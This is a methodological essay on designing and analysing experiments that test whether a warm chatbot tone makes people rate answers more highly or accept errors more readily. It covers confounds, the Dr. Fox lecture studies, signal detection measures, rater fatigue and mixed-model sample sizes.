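The plain difference between warm and neutral answers is zero, which is correct. A regression on tone and word count fits these four averages perfectly but gets both effects wrong. It estimates that each extra word adds 0.015 points and that warmth subtracts 0.3. At 60 words, the regression compares a warm answer to a simple question with a neutral answer to a complicated one.

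Comparing only answers to the same question removes this bias, but it can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of length, because every warm version is exactly 20 words longer. If the number of extra words varied between questions, the regression would produce an estimate, but it would depend on why some replies grew more than others. For example, a model may write more sympathy for distressed users, who may also value sympathy more.

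The same problem applies to readability, and *Personalized to Persuade* acknowledges it in its own covariate analysis. The unadjusted difference is still a valid estimate of the combined effect of tone and whatever changed with it, including the extra words. To estimate the effect of warmth at a fixed length, a researcher has to create warm and neutral replies of that length.

### When the formatting is the tone

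Emoji and exclamation marks are an exception to the rule of identical layout, because they convey much of the warmth in many warm replies. In *Personalized to Persuade*, the warm assistant praised the question, then put one emoji after its direct answer and another after the last bullet point. Removing the emoji, or adding them to the neutral version, would have reduced the difference in tone that the experiment was meant to create.

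Leaderboard figures show how adjustment can mislead. When LMArena put emoji count and tone into the same regression, the weight on emoji was almost zero (−0.004). But the language model that classified tone saw the emoji and was told to judge emotional expression, so its labels probably already reflected most of what the emoji conveyed. The weight suggests that extra emoji made little difference among answers with the same tone label, but it can't show that emoji have no effect on votes. In a regression by Zilinskas and colleagues that didn't include tone, an answer one standard deviation ahead in emoji had about 3% higher odds of winning.

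A researcher should decide in advance whether such marks belong to the tone. If they do, the researcher should include them in the warm version and report this. If the aim is to study kind wording alone, no version should have them. To learn how much they contribute, the researcher can test each wording with and without emoji.

Exclamation marks should not appear in the advice. "I'm sorry you're sleeping badly!" sounds friendly, but "See a doctor!" sounds urgent, and a reader could conclude that the cold is dangerous. Bold type causes the same problem, since bolding "trouble breathing" marks that warning as the most important. Such emphasis should be the same in every version.

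## Putting the same error in a warm and a flat answer

If warmth makes people think better of a correct answer, it does little harm. The worry is that people will also believe a warm chatbot when it is wrong. To measure this, researchers write a correct and a wrong version of the same answer, give each a warm and a flat (neutral) tone, and compare how often people accept the four results. For the question about antibiotics, the four answers might contain these sentences:

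| | Correct twin | Wrong twin |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | "See a doctor if yours lasts longer than 10 days." | "See a doctor if yours lasts longer than 30 days." |
| Warm | "I'm sorry you're sleeping badly! [...] See a doctor if yours lasts longer than 10 days." | "I'm sorry you're sleeping badly! [...] See a doctor if yours lasts longer than 30 days." |

This design crosses tone with correctness, pairing each tone with both a correct and an incorrect answer. The sentence with the error has to be identical in both tones, so the warm version leaves "please" out of that sentence.

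A study about errors also needs correct versions of the answers, because its results mean little without them. If warmth raises acceptance of the wrong 30-day limit from 40% to 53%, it may have made readers worse at telling a wrong limit from the right one, or it may have made them readier to accept anything, including the right limit.

### The Dr. Fox lectures

The design is older than chatbots. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had an actor lecture as "Dr. Fox" on mathematical game theory and the education of physicians. According to Armstrong (1980), the lecture consisted of double talk, false logic and contradictions, and the actor gave it three times to a total of 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists and administrators. The listeners found it clear and stimulating, and none realized it was nonsense. Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* describes a brilliant delivery, with a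 warm smile that made the audience feel the speaker cared.

Nobody heard the same nonsense in a dull voice, so the ratings don't show what the delivery contributed. Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, supplied the missing comparisons. The same actor recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. They covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, and he gave each one either flatly or with enthusiasm, humour and friendliness. Stories, unrelated examples and circular talk replaced the missing points. Each of 207 students watched one recording, rated it on an 18-item questionnaire and took a 26-question test. The mean scores were:

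| | 26 points | 14 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, expressive delivery | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Rating, flat delivery | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Test, expressive delivery | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Test, flat delivery | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

Cutting the flat lecture from 26 content points to 4 lowered its rating by 14.3. The same cut lowered the expressive lecture's rating by only 4.1, which was not statistically significant, and the interaction between content and delivery was significant (F(2, 201) = 4.3, p < .05). Ware and Williams concluded that students' ratings of an expressive lecturer do not reflect how much the lecture covers. This conclusion is slightly too strong because, with about 35 students per recording, the margin of error on the drop of 4.1 is roughly 6.5 points, so the true drop could be as large as 10. Each condition also consisted of one recording shown to one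 group, so a peculiarity of the recording or the group would look like an effect of content or delivery.

Students scored higher on the test after the expressive lecture at every level of content, and those who heard four points delivered expressively scored as well as those who heard all 26 delivered flatly. Some of the higher rating may therefore have been deserved, though Ware and Williams point out that a lively lecture may only have made students try harder on the test. *Teacher's nonverbal expressiveness boosts students' attitudes and achievements*, by Tikochinski, Babad and Hammer, reports three later experiments with 1,465 participants in which expressive teaching also improved both evaluations and learning. A warm answer could likewise be easier to understand, so a researcher should test comprehension before calling its higher rating a bias.

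Later critics found other reasons to doubt that a good delivery simply fools people. In *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, Marsh and Ware (1981) reanalysed two of the experiments and split the total rating into five parts. When students had an incentive to learn, expressiveness raised only their ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, while content affected their ratings of his knowledge. Without an incentive, expressiveness affected every part of the rating more than content did. This is a good reason to pay participants in chatbot studies for correct judgements and to ask them about accuracy and friendliness separately.

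Marsh, who reviewed research on student ratings in 1984, also objected to the filler that kept the lectures similar in length, because it may have made those with fewer teaching points seem confused. Someone who watches a single lecture also cannot know that four points is a small number. Marsh predicted that students would judge coverage better if they saw both lectures or had a textbook for comparison. Similarly, a reader who has never seen the full version of an answer may not notice that a warning is missing. Marsh cites a meta-analysis of the Dr. Fox experiments in which delivery had a large effect on ratings and a small one on test scores, and content had the opposite pattern. No interaction explained more than 5% of the variation in ratings.

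*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) showed the original video to new groups of students. They also rated the lecture favourably, but when the researchers asked them directly, they did not believe they had learned anything. People can enjoy a performance without believing it, so a high rating for a warm but wrong answer is poor evidence that the reader believed the error.

### Choosing the error

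Ware and Williams left points out of a lecture. A chatbot can also state something false, and the kind of error a researcher picks affects what the study measures:

| Type of error | Invented example | What a reader needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | "Antibiotics work against viruses." | Some medical knowledge |
| Wrong number | "See a doctor if yours lasts longer than 30 days." | The right number, or a sense of what is plausible |
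| Contradiction | "Most colds clear up within 10 days", then "Few colds clear up in under two weeks" | Careful reading |
| Omission | No mention of trouble breathing | Thinking of the danger without a prompt |

Contradictions within the answer are the best errors for testing whether warmth distracts people, because anyone who reads carefully can catch them. A test of whether people defer to a chatbot they like should instead use errors that conflict with something most participants already know.

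Some participants have to be able to catch the error. If readers of the flat answers accept the wrong version as often as the correct one, they can't tell the two apart, so warmth can't impair their ability to do so. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues came close to this, doing barely better than guessing. A pilot study using only flat answers can identify errors that are too easy or too hard to catch.

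Changing one claim often means changing others. If researchers edit an answer to call green mucus a sure sign of bacterial infection, they also have to change any statement that the user probably doesn't need antibiotics, unless the study is about contradictions. Some edits that look like errors leave the claim true. "Most colds clear up within 30 days" is true, because most clear up within 10.

The error's severity matters because readers have little reason to scrutinize a claim that can't hurt them. Experts can rate how much harm each error would cause if someone acted on it, so that the study includes both minor and serious ones. It is usually safest to put the error in the middle of the answer, because an error in the opening sentence would come right after the sympathy in the warm version but at the very start of the flat one.

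Researchers also have to verify that the answer they present as wrong is wrong, which can be difficult. One of the six questions that Yazan and colleagues used asked when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. They counted 2009 (France) as correct and 2000 (Estonia) as the error, but they note in their appendix that 2000 would be right if the question were about declaring internet access a human right. A participant who insisted on 2000 may therefore have been well informed. Another question was about forested area per person. Suriname was the correct answer when they collected their data, but Guyana later overtook it.

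Suitable errors are also becoming harder to find. Yazan and colleagues had planned to take all their questions from an archive of questions that chatbots had answered badly. Newer models could answer most of those, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves.

### Accepting more or noticing less

Warmth could make readers less strict, so that they accept more answers, both right and wrong, or less discerning, so that they are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates these effects. It assumes that each answer seems correct to the reader to some degree, and that the reader accepts any answer above a certain threshold. Right answers seem more correct on average, but some wrong answers seem more correct than some right ones.

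Let $H$ be the share of correct answers that people accept and $F$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong answers make. At zero, the reader can't tell them apart. Bias, $c$, is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means that the reader accepts answers more readily. Here is an invented flat condition with two possible results for the warm one:

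| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Warm, if readers become less strict | 80% | 53% | 0.77 | −0.46 |
| Warm, if readers become less discerning | 70% | 55% | 0.40 | −0.33 |

For the flat answers, $z(0.70)$ is 0.52 and $z(0.40)$ is −0.25, which gives a $d'$ of 0.78 after rounding. A study that looked only at wrong answers would find a rise of 13 points in one warm condition and 15 in the other, and might conclude that the same thing had happened in both. But the less strict readers distinguish right from wrong about as well as before, while the less discerning ones have lost half their sensitivity. (Their $c$ also falls, because they accept more answers overall.)

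The practical effect depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. A decision is good here if the reader accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the less strict readers make more good decisions than the readers of flat answers, by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 13 = 7.7 percentage points. If it is right half the time, they make fewer good decisions, by 1.5 points. The less discerning readers do worse than the readers of flat answers in both cases, by 1.5 points when the chatbot is right 90% of the time and 7.5 points when it is right half the time. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but one piece of dangerous advice could outweigh many small gains.

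The distinction also matters for preference labels. A developer whose raters are merely too generous to warm answers can compare answers in the same tone and still learn which ones are correct. But if raters can't tell right from wrong among warm answers, their labels contain less information about correctness, and no adjustment can restore it. The longer explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested seem to have made people less strict, since they raised people's confidence without clearly changing their ability to spot correct answers.

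Averaging over people can distort $d'$. Take two readers who each have a $d'$ of 1. One accepts 93% of correct answers and 69% of wrong ones, and the other accepts 31% and 7%. Together they accept 62% and 38%, which gives a $d'$ of only 0.62. So if warmth made some readers more trusting and others more suspicious, the combined figure would fall even though nobody had become worse at judging. With enough answers from each person, a researcher can calculate $d'$ separately for everyone. (When someone accepts all or none of the answers, $z$ is infinite, and the usual remedy is to add half a response to each count.)

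A regression can test the same thing. If $p$ is the probability of accepting an answer, and $W$ and $C$ equal 1 for warm and correct answers and 0 otherwise, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 W + b_2 C + b_3 WC.$$

Here $b_1$ is the effect of warmth on wrong answers and $b_1 + b_3$ is its effect on correct ones. If warmth only makes people less strict, $b_3$ should be close to zero. In the invented results, $b_3$ is 0.01 for the less strict readers and −0.61 for the less discerning ones.

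### Errors in assertive answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment on whether an answer's manner hides its errors, although it varied assertiveness rather than warmth. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers then marked the errors. Because the instructions might have changed the number of errors, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used their own judgments as the expert standard.

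Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the experts did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the experts found fewer.

However, the assertive and cautious answers did not contain the same errors. The instruction to sound uncertain raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison, which may have removed the harder requests from the cautious group. The remaining cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. Stated certainty is also part of an answer's content, so a reader who trusts a confident answer more may be responding to its content rather than its tone.

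A comparison of error rates also can't show whether crowdworkers became less strict or less discerning. Suppose that 20% of answers contain an error. Crowdworkers who catch half of these and wrongly flag 6% of the correct answers will report an error rate of 14.8%. More discerning crowdworkers, who catch 60% and wrongly flag 3.5%, will report the same rate. To tell the two groups apart, a researcher has to know whether each judged answer was correct.

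Hosking and colleagues also showed some answers with the wrong question. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's general impression of an answer influences how they judge each kind of error. A reader pleased by a warm answer could likewise mark too few errors, so it is better to ask readers whether a particular statement is true than whether the answer contains errors.

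### A warm chatbot that is wrong half the time

Yazan and colleagues came much closer to the crossed design, because they had the warm chatbot rewrite both correct and incorrect neutral answers. Each of the 199 participants in their final sample used either the warm or the neutral chatbot for all six multiple-choice questions. Three of the chatbot's answers, chosen at random for each participant, were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions or search the web before choosing one of four options, and their pay included an accuracy bonus of £0.10 per question.

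These are the estimated effects of warmth, in the same log-odds units as the regression above. The 95% intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect of warmth | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.07 to 1.37 | .030 |
| Agreement with correct answers | 0.66 | −0.03 to 1.35 | .057 |
| Agreement with all answers | 0.47 | −0.06 to 1.00 | .077 |
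| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | −0.88 to 0.30 | .347 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.18 | −0.11 to 0.47 | .225 |

An effect of 0.72 would raise a participant's chance of agreeing with the chatbot from 50% to 67%, and an effect of 0.66 would raise it to 66%. Yazan and colleagues treat the effect on wrong answers as more consequential because only that one is statistically significant. They acknowledge that warmth also increased agreement with correct answers, and they argue that warmth makes people more likely to trust the chatbot when they are uncertain.

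The results don't support a special effect on errors. Such an effect would show up as a difference between the two coefficients, and Yazan and colleagues report no test of that difference. A rough test is easy to do. The coefficients differ by 0.06. If the estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{0.33^2 + 0.35^2} \approx 0.48,$$

which is eight times the difference itself. The estimates are not really independent, because the same people contributed to both, and they come from separate models whose scales may differ slightly. Neither complication is likely to turn so small a gap into a clear difference.

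Any effect of warmth here looks more like a lower threshold than a loss of judgment, but the study is too small to settle this. On the same rough calculation, $b_3$ is −0.06, with an interval from −1.00 to 0.88, which includes the −0.61 of the invented readers who lost half their sensitivity.

Even the general effect on agreement is uncertain. When Yazan and colleagues analysed all 1,194 responses together, the estimate fell to 0.47 and was not significant. Accuracy also did not fall detectably when the chatbot was wrong. Agreement can rise without a matching loss of accuracy because every question had two other wrong options, and some people who would have chosen one of those may have chosen the chatbot's wrong answer instead.

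The estimates are harder to interpret because the statistical models adjust for things participants did or reported after seeing the chatbot's tone, including how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. This is the same mistake as adjusting for length. If warmth made the chatbot seem more capable, the adjustment would hide part of warmth's effect. Perceived difficulty was also by far the strongest predictor of agreement with wrong answers (−1.87), which is unsurprising because calling a question too hard for the chatbot is almost the same as disagreeing with it.

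Yazan and colleagues also excluded anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. That's a reasonable way to remove careless participants, but it uses the outcome to decide who stays in the analysis. If the warm chatbot led some people to accept everything quickly, the researchers dropped the people it had affected most.

Warmth had no detectable effect on whether participants checked the answers. Checking seemed habitual, since 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. About 60% never wrote to the chatbot, so most people saw only the prepared answers, which helps the comparison of tones.

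When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, three as a reason to trust it and four as a reason not to. One complained that the chatbot was "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Attentive participants will notice if half the answers in an experiment are wrong, and they may come to distrust cheerfulness in a way that users of a more accurate chatbot would not. A lower error rate would be more realistic, but each participant would have to answer more questions to encounter the same number of errors.

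### Errors in health advice

If a warm tone made people more likely to accept errors in particular, the effect would matter most in medicine. *Does empathetic artificial intelligence influence users' intention to accept health misinformation?* (2026), in the *Journal of Information Science*, addresses the concern that empathetic chatbots could spread false health information even as they make consultations more pleasant. A greater intention to accept misinformation would not by itself show that empathy impairs judgment. People would also have to judge correct advice in both tones, for the same reason that the antibiotics example needs correct versions of its answers.

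*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) varied the label on an answer rather than its tone. It compared doctors' answers with AI answers of differing accuracy, each labelled at random as the work of a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. According to the paper's full title, people over-trusted the AI answers and considered them as valid as doctors' answers despite their low accuracy. Participants said whether each response was valid, trustworthy and complete, and whether they would follow the advice or seek medical attention. These questions would suit a tone experiment because they cover both opinions and actions.

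Researchers who plant errors in health advice have to correct them afterwards. The debriefing should show each false statement the participant read next to the correct one, because someone who believed the 30-day limit won't learn that it was false from being told that some answers contained mistakes. It should also include a question to check that the participant understood the correction. The debriefing should come after the last rating, since an earlier correction would reveal the purpose of the study and make people more suspicious of the remaining answers. People who quit partway through need the corrections too, so the researcher should arrange in advance to send them.

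Some people will skip the debriefing, so the errors should do little harm if someone acts on them. For example, wrongly telling people to see a doctor after three days instead of ten would only send them too early. But readers may accept overcautious advice more readily than risky advice, so a study with only safe errors can't show whether warmth would make readers more likely to accept a dangerous one.

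## Assigning raters, limiting fatigue and analysing the ratings

Once the matched versions are ready, the researcher has to decide which of them each rater will see. There are three common schemes:

| Scheme | What one rater sees | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tone per rater | Six warm answers, or six neutral ones | The rater can't compare the tones | Harsh and generous raters add noise |
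| Both tones, different items | Three warm and three neutral answers, each to a different question | The rater's harshness cancels out | Contrast between the tones |
| Side by side | The warm and neutral versions of one answer together | The rater's opinion of the content cancels out too | Tone is all that is left to judge |

Showing each rater one tone comes closest to ordinary use, because people rarely see how a colder chatbot would have worded the same advice. But it makes the comparison less precise, because a few extra generous raters in the warm group can make warmth look better than it is. In the example below, about 580 raters who see one tone each give the same precision as 200 raters who see both.

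But showing each rater both tones can change the effect the researcher wants to measure. A neutral reply that would seem polite by itself may seem brusque after two warm ones. If warmth by itself raises ratings by 0.2, but the contrast raises warm ratings by another 0.1 and lowers neutral ratings by 0.1, the study will find an effect of 0.4. Raters may also work out that the study is about tone and give the ratings they think the researcher wants. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) warn of both problems in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*.

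Some political scientists think such worries are often exaggerated. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, recommend measuring the same respondents more than once. Their preprint, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, reports six studies in which this made the estimates much more precise and caused little or no bias. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* reached the conclusion in its title after testing the idea again with six classic experiments and 13,163 American adults. These results may not apply to tone. Respondents who answer a policy question twice may not notice what changed in between, but a rater is almost certain to notice that some replies begin with "I'm sorry you're sleeping badly!" and others don't.

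Researchers who show both tones should counterbalance them, so that every item appears equally often in each tone and every rater sees equally many of each:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the raters | Warm | Neutral | Warm | Neutral |
| The other half | Neutral | Warm | Neutral | Warm |

Each rater then gets the items in a new random order. *QoNext* (2025) used a similar scheme to study how the speed and delays of a chatbot's output affect its ratings. Participants rated 54 answers per session, and the researchers spread the settings for each question evenly over the participants. Counterbalancing prevents one tone from getting more of the easy questions, but it doesn't remove contrast, which pushes the ratings of the two tones apart whatever order they come in.

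A simple check is to analyse each rater's first rating separately, because raters give it before they see another tone. The estimate will be imprecise, but an effect much smaller than the overall one would suggest that raters are reacting to the contrast between tones.

### When everyone sees everything

An eye-tracking experiment with a medical chatbot shows how hard it is to interpret a large effect from repeated exposure. Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, showed 80 university students 18 still pictures of a chatbot's screen. Each screen had a photograph of a woman, a cartoon woman or an abstract icon. The reply on it was either empathic or gave the same medical information without the sympathy. Every student saw all 18 screens in random order, in a session of 25 to 30 minutes, and rated each one on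 seven-point scales. The mean trust ratings were:

| Picture | Empathic reply | Plain reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 6.04 | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Cartoon | 5.14 | 4.28 | 0.86 |
| Icon | 3.73 | 3.19 | 0.54 |

The effect of empathy on trust had a partial eta squared of 0.741, which is enormous by the standards of psychology. It is easy to misread this as meaning that empathy explains three quarters of trust. The statistic is

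$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{\text{variation due to empathy}}{\text{variation due to empathy} + \text{error variation}},$$

and when everyone sees both kinds of reply, the error term leaves out the stable differences between trusting and distrustful people. It covers only how much the effect itself varied from student to student. The average gap was 0.79 points. If separate groups had seen the two kinds of reply and produced the same gap, the published standard deviations (about 0.85) imply a value of roughly 0.18. So the figure of 0.741 mostly shows that the students agreed about which replies deserved more trust.

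A gap of 0.79 points is still large, and the procedure may have inflated it. Ouyang and colleagues told the students the purpose of the study beforehand, and after a few screens it would have been obvious that only the picture and the sympathy kept changing. Screens with a photograph also scored 2.1 points higher on trust than screens with an icon, which strengthens this suspicion. A photograph probably wouldn't make people trust a medical chatbot that much more in ordinary use. More likely, the students noticed what had changed and used the scale to record it. No group saw only one kind of screen, so the published results can't show how much of the gap comes from comparing screens. The first-answer check could help, since the order was random and about 40 students should have seen an empathic reply first.

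The pilot study has the same weakness, because its 30 student participants also saw all 18 screens. They rated the empathic replies at 5.09 for empathy and the plain ones at 2.61, but the gap might have been smaller if each student had seen only one kind. The empathic replies also contained reassurance, such as telling the user that the problem was quite common, which changes the content as well as the tone. The students looked at the text of the empathic replies for about a third longer, but those replies were also longer because of the added sympathy.

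### Choosing between two versions

Side-by-side choice most closely matches how annotators produce preference labels. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which covers legal work, it was also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes compared with 4.73 for scoring against a rubric. The comparisons were better at detecting the quality differences the researchers had built in.

When raters compare matched versions side by side, tone is the only difference they can judge. If they all find the warm reply slightly better, they will all choose it, even if ratings of each reply on its own would differ by only 0.05. The answers in real preference data also differ in facts, detail and advice, so tone has less influence on the choice. A 90% win rate for warmth in a side-by-side experiment therefore doesn't mean that warmth decides most preference labels.

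To find out how much tone counts against other qualities, researchers can add pairs that differ in both tone and correctness. Suppose that raters choose the warm version over the neutral one 60% of the time when both are correct, and the correct version over the wrong one 80% of the time when both are neutral. (These figures are invented.) In the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps are 0.41 for warmth and 1.39 for correctness. The model predicts that a warm, wrong answer will beat a neutral, correct one in

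$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.41 - 1.39)}} \approx 27\%$$

of choices. If the warm, wrong answer wins much more often than that, warmth may be making the error harder to notice.

Slight preferences are also unstable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Because the slight preferences were so inconsistent, the researchers used only the strong ones to test models. That would be a mistake in a tone experiment, where most preferences are probably slight, because it would keep only the raters who care most about tone.

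Each tone should come first, or appear on the left, in half of the pairs, because an answer's position can also affect its rating. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), people rated two answers one after the other, as text or as synthetic speech, and gave the second slightly higher ratings.

### What fatigue does to a tone effect

Checking whether an answer is right takes much more effort than noticing that it is friendly. Tired raters who stop checking facts may go by surface cues like tone and length, which would make the tone effect grow during the session. Others may give every answer the same score, such as a 4 (known as straight-lining), which would make the effect shrink. These changes can cancel out in the average. Suppose the effect is 0.30 at the start. By the end, 30% of raters are straight-lining, and the effect among the others has risen to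 0.43. The average effect is still 0.30, even though all the raters have changed how they rate.

There is little direct evidence about which of these happens. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) predicts that raters' preference for validating answers grows with exposure to the material, but does not test the prediction on raters. The best measurements come from related tasks.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of seven batches of 500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Haste does not seem to explain the fall in agreement,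 because the biggest gain in speed came while agreement was still high, and the students spent at least as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

The time between the students' labels for the same tweet was a better predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches also coincided with tests and deadlines, which spread the work over more days. Students who label a tweet within a minute of one another may be sitting together and discussing it, so the result doesn't prove that labelling at the same time improves quality.

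Abdulmumin and colleagues also suspect two of the students of labelling without much thought, because their average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. This is weak evidence of inattention, because the overall mix of labels would produce an average run of about 1.6 even in random order.

Shorter sessions look safer. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, participants judged 20 pairs each, and text pairs took 79 seconds on average, or about 26 minutes in all. Participants sped up, and the published estimate implies that the last text pair took a little under 60% as long as the first. Ratings did not drift detectably, so Broukhim and colleagues conclude that people became more efficient and that sessions of up to an hour are workable. That conclusion is reasonable for average ratings but less safe for tone experiments,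 because a rater can stop checking facts and still give the same ratings on average. Even over the six questions that Yazan and colleagues asked, people used the chatbot less as they went on.

A rater who works at a steady pace may still be skimming. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked annotators to read 60 pairs of stories, each story about 500 words long, and rate them on six qualities. Median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair, or about two to seven hours in total. The researchers kept one very fast annotator partly because that person's pace was consistent. But to finish a pair in 108 seconds, someone would have to read more than 550 words a minute and still find time to do the ratings.

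Hidden repeats are more informative. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators mark annoying phrases in research papers, and showed each of them 80 items a second time without saying so. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 items, and the other to 67. The second annotator also found phrases annoying more often in a later batch, labelled on a different day, while the rate stayed flat within each batch. Because the items came in random order, this change affects all the compared groups about equally. Random order does the same in a tone experiment, provided that fatigue changes the ratings of both tones by the same amount.

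### Short blocks and fair exclusions

Nobody has established how many answers a person can judge before tone starts to count for more or less, so it is sensible to keep sessions to about 20 minutes and split them into blocks of six or so answers with breaks. Random order then spreads the remaining fatigue over both tones. To test whether the tone effect changes during a session, a researcher can add a tone-by-position term to the analysis:

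$$\text{rating} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 P + \beta_3 TP + \text{other terms}.$$

Here $T$ is ½ for warm answers and −½ for neutral ones, and $P$ runs from −½ for the first answer to ½ for the last. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the tone effect in the middle of the session, and $\beta_3$ is how much that effect changes from beginning to end.

This test needs a lot of data. With 200 raters who each judge six answers, and a residual standard deviation of 1, the standard error of $\beta_3$ is at least 0.17. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the tone effect only if the change were about 0.47, which is larger than most tone effects. A non-significant result therefore doesn't rule out fatigue.

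Attention checks catch raters who aren't reading at all. Broukhim and colleagues began with a pair of responses, one of them plainly nonsense, and excluded the 9% of text raters and 13% of audio raters who preferred the nonsense. Answers paired with the wrong question, like those Hosking and colleagues used, can also serve as a check. The check should come before the first real rating and have a neutral tone. If it comes later, the tone a rater has been reading could affect whether they pass, and the exclusions could leave different kinds of people in the two groups.

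Exclusions can remove a large share of the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgments for being incomplete, failing attention checks or showing "other abnormal annotator behaviors", a category that leaves much to the researchers' discretion. *Close to the same*, a study of memory, recruited 695 people for a seven-minute online survey and excluded 345 of them. But the researchers had registered the exclusion rules beforehand, so they couldn't choose the exclusions that gave the best result.

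Excluding raters because of the ratings they gave is risky, even when a researcher fixes the rule in advance. Someone who gives six warm answers the same score may be straight-lining, or may find them equally good. It is better to keep such people in the main analysis and report a second analysis without them.

### Why items need sampling too

Researchers usually accept that 200 raters are a sample, and that another 200 would give a slightly different result. The questions are also a sample. Sympathy may improve a reply about a lingering cold but irritate someone who asked how to reset a router, so the average effect depends on which questions the study includes. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point about experiments with words in 1973. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), by Judd, Westfall and Kenny, extended it to social psychology and showed that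 ignoring the variation between stimuli can seriously bias the results.

Effects can vary a lot between items. When Broukhim and colleagues compared preferences for spoken and written answers on a 100-point scale, the average difference was 1.7 points and not significant, but it varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 13 points. If the effect of tone varied that much, a study with six prompts could easily find that tone helps or hurts, depending on the prompts.

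The usual remedy is a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much raters and items differ as well as the average effect. For rater $i$ and item $j$, it is

$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \tau T_{ij} + a_i + b_i T_{ij} + c_j + d_j T_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

The average tone effect is $\tau$, and $T$ is again ½ or −½. The terms $a_i$ and $c_j$ allow for generous raters and for answers that everyone likes. The tone slopes, $b_i$ and $d_j$, allow warmth to matter more to some raters and on some items. Their standard deviations are $\tau_R$ and $\tau_I$. Everything else is in $e_{ij}$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the statistics language R, the lme4 package fits this model with one line:

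`lmer(rating ~ tone + (tone | rater) + (tone | item))`

For side-by-side choices, a logistic version predicts the log-odds of choosing the warm answer, with a term for which answer was on the left.

Leaving out the tone slopes for items brings back the problem the model is supposed to solve. Another common shortcut is to analyse the raters' averages and the items' averages separately. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that this is better than ignoring the items but doesn't keep the false positive rate at the intended level.

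### How many raters and how many items

When every rater sees both tones and the design is balanced, a formula from Judd and colleagues, rewritten for this coding of tone, gives the approximate standard error of the tone effect:

$$SE^2 = \frac{\tau_R^2}{R} + \frac{\tau_I^2}{I} + \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

$R$ is the number of raters, $I$ the number of items and $N$ the total number of ratings. More raters reduce the first and last terms, but only more items reduce the middle one. Suppose that $\tau_R$ and $\tau_I$ are both 0.3 and $\sigma$ is 1. The last column shows the tone effect that each study would have about an 80% chance of detecting:

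| Raters | Answers per rater | Items in the pool | Standard error | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 6 | 0.137 | 0.44 |
| 400 | 6 | 6 | 0.130 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 6 | 60 | 0.073 | 0.20 |
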